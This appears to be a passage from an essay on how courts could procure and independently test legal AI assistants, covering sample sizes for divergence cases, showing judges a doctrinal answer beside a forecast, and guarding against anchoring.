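Vendors have an interest in choosing tests their products do well on. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) describes work by Neel Guha, Daniel Ho and colleagues on who tests legal AI and with what incentives. They point out that testing is expensive, much of the data is confidential, and people know little about how often these systems make mistakes. They suggest that, where there is enough money, a neutral public body could run the tests, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for facial recognition.

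A court buying an AI assistant should make the vendor state in writing whether the assistant aims to match past decisions or to apply doctrine. Someone other than the vendor should then test it on recent cases from that court that the vendor has not seen, and repeat the test after every update.

The court should also insist on enough divergence cases. An assistant that follows doctrine in 15 of 20 such cases has a measured rate of 75 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be between about 53 and 89 percent. With 200 divergence cases, the margin would be about six points either way. If a fifth of cases are divergence cases, lawyers would have to review about 1,000 cases to find 200.

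A court could buy both kinds of assistant and show judges a forecast beside a doctrinal answer. The main advantage is that a disagreement could alert a judge to a divergence case. In the 100-case example, if the two assistants' errors are independent, they will disagree in about 22 cases. Of these, 12 or 13 are divergence cases, and the other nine or so are shared cases in which one assistant has made a mistake. In the remaining seven or eight divergence cases, the assistants will agree and the judge will get no warning.

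Disagreement between the two assistants is therefore a reason to look again. Their agreement is only weak reassurance, especially if both run on the same language model, because they may make the same mistakes.

Medvedeva and McBride oppose any system that allows or requires judges to check their decisions against predictions. They think judges should decide by law, without deferring to machines. Showing two outputs on one screen could also tempt a judge to choose whichever supports her first impression. A court could reduce these risks by showing the doctrinal answer from the start but withholding the forecast until the judge has recorded a provisional view. The outputs need plain labels, such as "what the law as stated requires" and "what judges here have done", and the forecast should include the number of past cases it is based on.

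For many questions, the judge needs only one output. If a rule is clear and an applicant plainly meets it, she doesn't need to know how often her colleagues have ignored it. The forecast is most useful when doctrine leaves her to weigh the factors herself, as with the ninety-day delay.

The JudgeGPT trial compared judges who had one assistant with judges who had none, so it provides no evidence on whether two outputs are better than one. A court could test this by randomly giving some judges only the doctrinal answer and others both outputs. It could include cases where lawyers had already established that the two outputs conflict, and measure how often judges in each group noticed the conflict and gave a legal reason for their choice.
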